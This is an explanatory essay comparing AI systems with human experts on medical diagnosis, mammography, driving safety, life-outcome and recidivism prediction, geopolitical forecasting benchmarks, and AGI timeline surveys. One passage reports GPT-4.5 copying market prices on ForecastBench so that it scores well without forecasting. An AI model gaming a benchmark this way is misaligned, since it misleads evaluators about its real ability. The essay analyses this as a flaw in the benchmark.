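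*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the 2025 version of Microsoft's study. Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has come to hospital with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped.

A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or machine requests. If the real hospital never ran a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as doubtful and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, since any remaining error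 would barely change the treatment.

MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five members. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, another picks tests to tell them apart, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, attributed the illness to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

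On average, however, the panel reduced costs more than it improved accuracy. In the 2025 version, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases by itself and 81.9% with the standard panel, while the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from o3, a general-purpose model that OpenAI sold to the public.

The doctors' accuracy depended a good deal on whether they could look things up. Park reported that, in the version *Science* published, general physicians diagnosed 22% of the hard cases correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. The system was 3.7 times as accurate as the doctors without references, which was the figure in the headline, and 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. Access to references closed nearly a quarter of the gap. On a second set of cases, from American emergency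 admissions, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

A lead of 47 percentage points over doctors with textbooks is too large to dismiss, but it matters which doctors the machine was compared with. Of the 21 physicians in the 2025 version, 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. Park relayed a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. Nori and colleagues also asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

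Each case has a correct diagnosis to mark against only because real doctors, helped by specialists and laboratories, eventually worked it out, so 36% is a poor estimate of what human medicine can do with such patients. A hospital team would not necessarily score 100%, since journals seldom publish unsolved cases and the real teams may have taken weeks. The 36% figure is a better estimate of what a patient would get from a family doctor working alone, which is the realistic alternative for many people in remote places.

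The hard cases also included no healthy patients, as Nori and colleagues pointed out, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that diagnosed rare diseases too readily would lose no points on such a test, but in a family practice it might send hundreds of people with ordinary headaches for scans. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) added that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

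The lead has been smaller in other studies based on hospital records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) described one in which an OpenAI model diagnosed 67% of emergency cases correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that the model worked from text alone, while doctors in practice can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

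*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a system called MIRA, which had to request information from the records of American hospital patients. On the cases given to both MIRA and ten doctors, MIRA was right about 88% of the time, while the doctors averaged 78%. Four of the doctors were board-certified physicians at a German university hospital, but another four were still in training, including one who was newly licensed.

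Machines have outperformed generalist doctors on written cases. These studies used OpenAI models that were well out of date when the results appeared, so a current model would probably lead by more. The smaller gaps may also reflect easier cases and better-matched doctors.

### Breast screening with real patients

Randomised trials are much better evidence because they show what happens to patients afterwards. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported the latest results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score,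 and marked anything suspicious.

Radiologists in MASAI still decided whom to call back, so the trial did not test the software alone. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In MASAI, the software mainly let fewer radiologists do the same work.

The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) was the number of interval cancers, defined as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a good measure of misses because a tumour that the radiologists overlooked has time to become apparent. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading.

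ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers against 93, and with counts that small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer to 19% more. What Gommers and colleagues did establish was non-inferiority, meaning that they could rule out an increase larger than a margin they had fixed beforehand. That is a firmer finding than parity.

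The rate of false alarms did not rise either. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of this difference comes from extra cancers found at the screening itself, so it probably overstates the improvement in catching dangerous tumours. An earlier report from the trial counted 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers were probably growing so slowly that a later round would have caught them in time, or that they would never have made the woman ill.

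The same earlier report put the reduction in radiologists' reading workload at 44%. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reason, without believing that it saves more lives.

### Driving

Robotaxis drive almost entirely without human help. Nobody sits behind the wheel, although remote staff can advise the car in confusing situations. Waymo bases its claims on published crash rates that cover its 271 million driverless miles through June 2026.

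| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If Waymo's true average were 8.8 crashes, or 15% of 58, it would have had only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Even with so few crashes, then, chance alone cannot plausibly bring the reduction below about 85%. The remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of 58 crashes for human drivers.

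Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because human crash rates vary widely by place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of human injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

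Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile has the opposite effect, making human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the number of crashes per mile is little more than half the number of crashed vehicles per mile. The right comparison is with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile.

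Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, and it does have gaps. The mileage estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though people crash more often late at night. None of its main cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

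The effect of newer cars, which might prevent injuries whoever drives them, is easier to account for. A study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of robotaxi driving with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Bodily injury claims were still 90% lower for the robotaxis.

Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and even a car that drives perfectly can do little to avoid being hit from behind. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference too small to show whether it does better than the benchmark.

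Small counts also make some local figures look better than they are. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted the company as saying that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its Atlanta mileage, while Waymo had none. Waymo's table lists this as a 100% reduction, but if its cars were exactly as dangerous as a typical driver, the chance of seeing no such crashes would still be e^(−1.2), or 30%.

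Deaths are rarer still. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge them and does not report them separately. By the 3/n rule, even a record with no deaths would not quite be enough yet. Waymo instead points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the company chose and ran the test, and replaying human crashes can't reveal the kinds of mistake that only a machine would make.

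The comparison also excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. On city streets in good weather, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than the drivers they replace, and the evidence for this is about as clear as any on this subject.

### Predicting how lives turn out

Pessimists can point to a different kind of task, predicting how people's lives turn out. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, published in 2020 by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than 100 co-authors, reports the results of a contest based on the Fragile Families study. That study had followed thousands of American children from birth, many of them with unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the child or household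 when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

The organisers scored each model on families whose results they had held back, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is what happened, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average among the families whose results the teams could see. A model that gives everybody the average scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four predictors, chosen by a sociologist, did almost as well as the winners. Machine learning had added very little to what Dawes could have done by hand.

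This result casts doubt on systems sold as able to identify which families will run into trouble. It does not show that people predict better, because no social workers took part in the contest. If a child's grades depend largely on events that have not yet happened, such as a new teacher or a parent's illness, social workers can't foresee those events either.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They concluded that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some of the error comes from events that happened after the data were collected, and some from important facts that no survey asked about.

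Better records do help with some outcomes. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a model on Danish registers that list people's jobs, incomes and medical visits day by day. They tested it on a sample of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within the next four years. The model was right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did clearly better than the standard methods they tried. But death in middle age may be easier to predict from such records than eviction, because it often follows illnesses already on the register, while an eviction may follow a quarrel with a landlord that nobody wrote down.

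The other famous counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use to assess defendants and prisoners. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), then at Dartmouth College, tested it against members of the public. They paid people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. The readers guessed whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years.

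Individual readers averaged about 62% accuracy. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of 20 readers on each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The readers and COMPAS also showed similar racial disparities in their errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the readers' vote wrongly marked 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants as likely reoffenders, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS.

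Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS with a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Their study is therefore a good argument against paying for a complicated score where a simple one would do. It is a weaker argument for leaving the prediction to a judge, because the people matched COMPAS as a panel of 20, which largely cancelled out their individual inconsistencies, and a defendant normally faces one judge. Many people took the study to mean that algorithms have no place in court, but that does not follow from these results.

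In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But the algorithms beat the people on three other sets of defendants. The algorithms also did better when the description included more risk factors, which suggests that people struggled to use the extra information.

The gap was especially wide when Lin and colleagues did not tell participants after each guess whether they were right. Dressel and Farid had given their participants that feedback every time. It helps people learn how common reoffending is in the group they are assessing, but judges seldom get anything like it.

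## Whether AI now forecasts world events as well as the best people

People who forecast elections, wars and interest rates usually find out within months whether they were right, whereas judges seldom learn whether they were right about a defendant. Some forecasters do well year after year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found them by running tournaments in the 2010s, and called them superforecasters. They set a much higher standard for AI than the paid readers who matched COMPAS, and forecasters have argued since July 2026 about whether AI has caught up with them.

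On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. That October, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared the two predictions with test results and judged Cowen "closer to the mark".

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that people already forecast nearly as well as chance allows. The blogger Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, quoted the passage in Astral Codex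 Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) and had found no decisive refutation of the claim. If AI catches up with the best people and then stops improving, Silver will have been wrong and Narayanan and Kapoor right.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always right scores 0.

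Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening and a forecaster gives it probability p. The forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's mistake. It is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster will score 0.21 on average. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the best people's mistakes are already small and that most of what remains in their scores is chance. Brier scores alone can't confirm this, because nobody observes q.

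Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who only forecasts whether old world records will survive another week can get a nearly perfect score, close to 0, without any skill. This makes it hard to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, in which it asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from published statistics. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The institute takes the other half, called market questions, from prediction platforms. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

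Superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error. If the market probability was 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16, and a 70% forecast gets an adjusted score of 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. If the market probability was 95% and the event happened, a 90% forecast has a much better raw score of 0.01 but a worse adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.0025 = +0.0075. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well other forecasters did, allowing for their skill. The institute then adds a constant so that published scores look like ordinary Brier scores.

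In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than if they had always said 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Assuming that trend continued, Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

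By early 2026 outside teams had entered their own systems, and the gap was down to 0.017. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, still projected that it would close in November 2026. One of the two leading entries came from the company Cassi AI. Its system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. If the result is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it.

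AI caught up sooner than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Even a p-value of 0.14 is only weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

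Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results for dataset questions alone.

The institute cautioned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also said the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

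### Whether the comparison was fair

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its reply, *Not So Fast*, identified real weaknesses in the comparison. The superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Earlier randomised trials found that teams of forecasters consistently outperform individuals.

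The lack of teamwork matters more than the age of the human forecasts, especially for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is mainly about teams. People's skill at forecasting has probably not changed much in two years except through using AI. But the comparison also favoured people in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out that the human score comes from the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This advantage is smaller against Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

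Good Judgment also objected that too many questions reward looking things up. Even the market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. So an AI system that matches superforecasters on temperatures and share prices might still do worse on questions such as whether a new government will survive its first crisis, which are closer to what Good Judgment's clients ask.

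Some superforecasters worried about the number of entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems were all slightly worse than superforecasters, and each had an independent 10% chance of beating them by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Luck is a less convincing explanation for 17 entries doing so at once, although three of those came from one company and all 17 benefit when the questions happen to suit machines.

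The objection that models copy market prices began with the institute's own finding. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the price as its forecast. A model that copies the price will score well even if it can't forecast.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked in *The Copier Line* whether copying market prices could explain the newer results. On the adjusted scale, a forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would score exactly 0. Entrants saw a price that was ten days older, and submitting it would score about +0.008. Cassi's system scored −0.022 and the superforecasters −0.017, so copying either price cannot explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen the older prices, and some mentioned them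 in their reasoning.

Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the price they had seen, and after a correction for running so many tests, none had clearly beaten it. Dominus argued that the two best scores still deserved attention because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for ranking so high on much the same data. The superforecasters' score also comes from only 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval, from −0.035 to −0.002, easily includes Cassi's score. So Cassi's lead on market questions doesn't show that its system forecasts better than superforecasters do.

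Good Judgment also pointed to a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The central bank cut rates, giving the superforecasters a Brier score of 0 and the AI roughly 0.01. Had it held rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the AI about 0.81, which would have cancelled the superforecasters' advantage from about 19 such meetings. There are only eight meetings a year, far too few to establish who forecasts them better.

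### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving people and bots the same questions in the same weeks. For the human team, it selects ten professional forecasters, or Pros, based on their record on the platform. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hides these forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It picks the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on questions that the Pros do not answer, so luck in qualifying does not raise a bot's score in the comparison.

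Metaculus scores the teams against each other with

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the Pros gave it. If the bots said 70% and the Pros 80%, and the event happened, the bots get −13.4 points. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative one means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
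|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

In mid-2025 the Pros were far ahead of the bots (p = 0.00001), and Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' favour. The bots' score of −20.03 means that, averaged over all questions, they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus as evidence that people still led by a large margin, but Wilson (2026) did not publish the spring results until September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

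On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points between the bots and the Pros, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The p-value also implies the interval in the last row of the table, which shows that the bots might really be six points better than the Pros or six points worse.

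The result does rule out a gap like the one in mid-2025. Combining the two 2026 tournaments narrows the range further. If the true gap was the same in both, the best estimate is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to +2.1. The Pros may still be slightly better, but probably by no more than about four points.

The strongest individual people also remain hard to beat. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the scores were close partly because the bots won by larger margins when they won. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, so "AI" here means the best specialised systems, not any chatbot an official might use.

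For questions that resolve within a few months and have a clear answer, Cowen's prediction now looks right and Silver's much too slow. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he describes AI forecasters as close to top human performance. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such forecasters, but the Metaculus results support him.

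### A ceiling or a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if people and machines were both close to the limit that chance sets, so parity is not evidence against them. The best argument against them is that people may be limited by time instead. De Neufville says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An event that looks 70% likely to someone who reads the newspapers may look 90% likely to someone who has read everything relevant. The error that seemed to come from chance would then shrink from 0.21 to 0.09.

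More reading can't improve a forecast when the relevant facts don't exist yet, as with the job losses and evictions in the Fragile Families contest. A forecast of next month's election may have plenty of room for improvement, much more than a forecast of an election four years away. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about some geopolitical questions and wrong about others.

One test of their claim is to compare the forecasts. Two forecasters who had reached the limit with the same information would give the same probabilities. If two forecasters have equal Brier scores but often disagree, they cannot both be at the limit, because the average of their forecasts will score better than either. If they differ by 20 percentage points on every question, averaging improves the score by (0.2 / 2)² = 0.01, which is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Agreement would be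 weaker evidence that both had reached the limit, since people and machines could share the same mistake.

The ceiling could also differ between ordinary forecasts and the ones that decision-makers need most. A minister usually wants to know what difference a policy would make. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

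People and machines also forecast AI progress poorly. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI has since solved one. One miss proves little, but Alexander says both groups underestimate AI progress every year. When both make the same large mistake on a subject, their equal accuracy isn't evidence that chance prevents better forecasts.

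The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. New human forecasts would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. Good Judgment expects the round to repeat the earlier flaws. It has proposed a competition in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers. That competition would also be a fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim if the people could work in teams and use simple tools.

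Repeated contests of this sort should show whether AI stops at the human level. Astral Codex Ten suggested in July 2026 that there would be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The time needed depends on the size of AI's lead. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in Metaculus's spring tournament, a bot lead of ten points would be clear after a single season. A lead of two points would take about 320 shared questions to establish, or a little over three tournaments. A lead of one point would take nearly 1,300 questions and more than four years, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that so small a lead is not meaningful.

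## When each side expects machines to overtake people, and why they differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also surveys a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about the future of AI. The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry. In the eighth round of this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the questions included when AGI would arrive.

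### What the expert panel expects

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it is on sale and passes two tests. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional did them in 2025. A system that only read mammograms would fail this test, however well it read them. Second, it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

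The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By the same arithmetic, it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are only approximate because they treat the medians as if they were one person's forecast.

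The forecast date depends heavily on how people define machines overtaking humans. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. That question required only good performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. LEAP's experts gave a much more demanding milestone about a 20% chance by nearly the same date.

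LEAP also asked when panellists would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it first exists. Questions about what other people will think are easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error involving an earlier question of this kind.

Experts and the public also answered a separate question about whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58.3% expected people to get better, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. The gap between the groups doesn't show that the public doubts the machines, because the question was about people's own abilities. Someone could expect machines to become superb at diagnosis and doctors to get worse at it for lack of practice.

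### What has happened since May

Before the survey closed, AI already seemed to be improving faster than the panel's short-term forecasts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how many hours they take skilled people. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

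METR published a more important result on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

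The measurement comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was only 1.4 across models from all developers. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

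Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that this figure applied only to well-specified tasks. That limit matters for consequential decisions. A programmer can usually run a test to see whether code works, but a judge has no comparable test for how to weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of a crime.

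The panel gave all its AGI dates before METR's report. AI has also since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which leading forecasters had considered very unlikely to happen this year. The same panellists would probably give earlier dates now, although nobody will know how much earlier until the institute asks them again. But faster AI research doesn't bring AI equally close to doing every occupation, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires all of them.

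### Why change could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change starts from four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can move. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individual users or firms adopt them, and use spreads through society as organisations and laws adjust. A laboratory may produce a better diagnostic model in a month, but a hospital still has to test it, buy it, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

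Safety is the main limit where errors do serious harm. The Epic sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, shows why testing takes so long. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the company's tests it got credit for detecting cases that a doctor had already noticed. Hospitals want the warning earlier, before anyone has prescribed antibiotics.

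Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not test unsafe cars freely on public roads. Much of the knowledge a system needs is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

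Organisations then need time to reorganise. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station, because they needed to change factory layouts and retrain workers to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, although it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, but people can still have a tool without relying on it.

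Their own evidence makes their argument hard to apply to decisions about people. Most of the roughly 50 decision systems they examined use statistical techniques that are decades old. They rightly read this as proof that modern AI spreads slowly in high-stakes settings, but institutions had still adopted those older systems widely. So agencies that are slow to take up better methods can still be quick to hand decisions to worse ones.

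The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* objects to a different step. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically fair. A technology with gradual effects can still lead to outcomes that electricity never did, and AI, unlike electricity, could help do the research that improves it.

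### Why change could take a few years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a company's AI takes over coding and then research. Each better model speeds up work on the next, and the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

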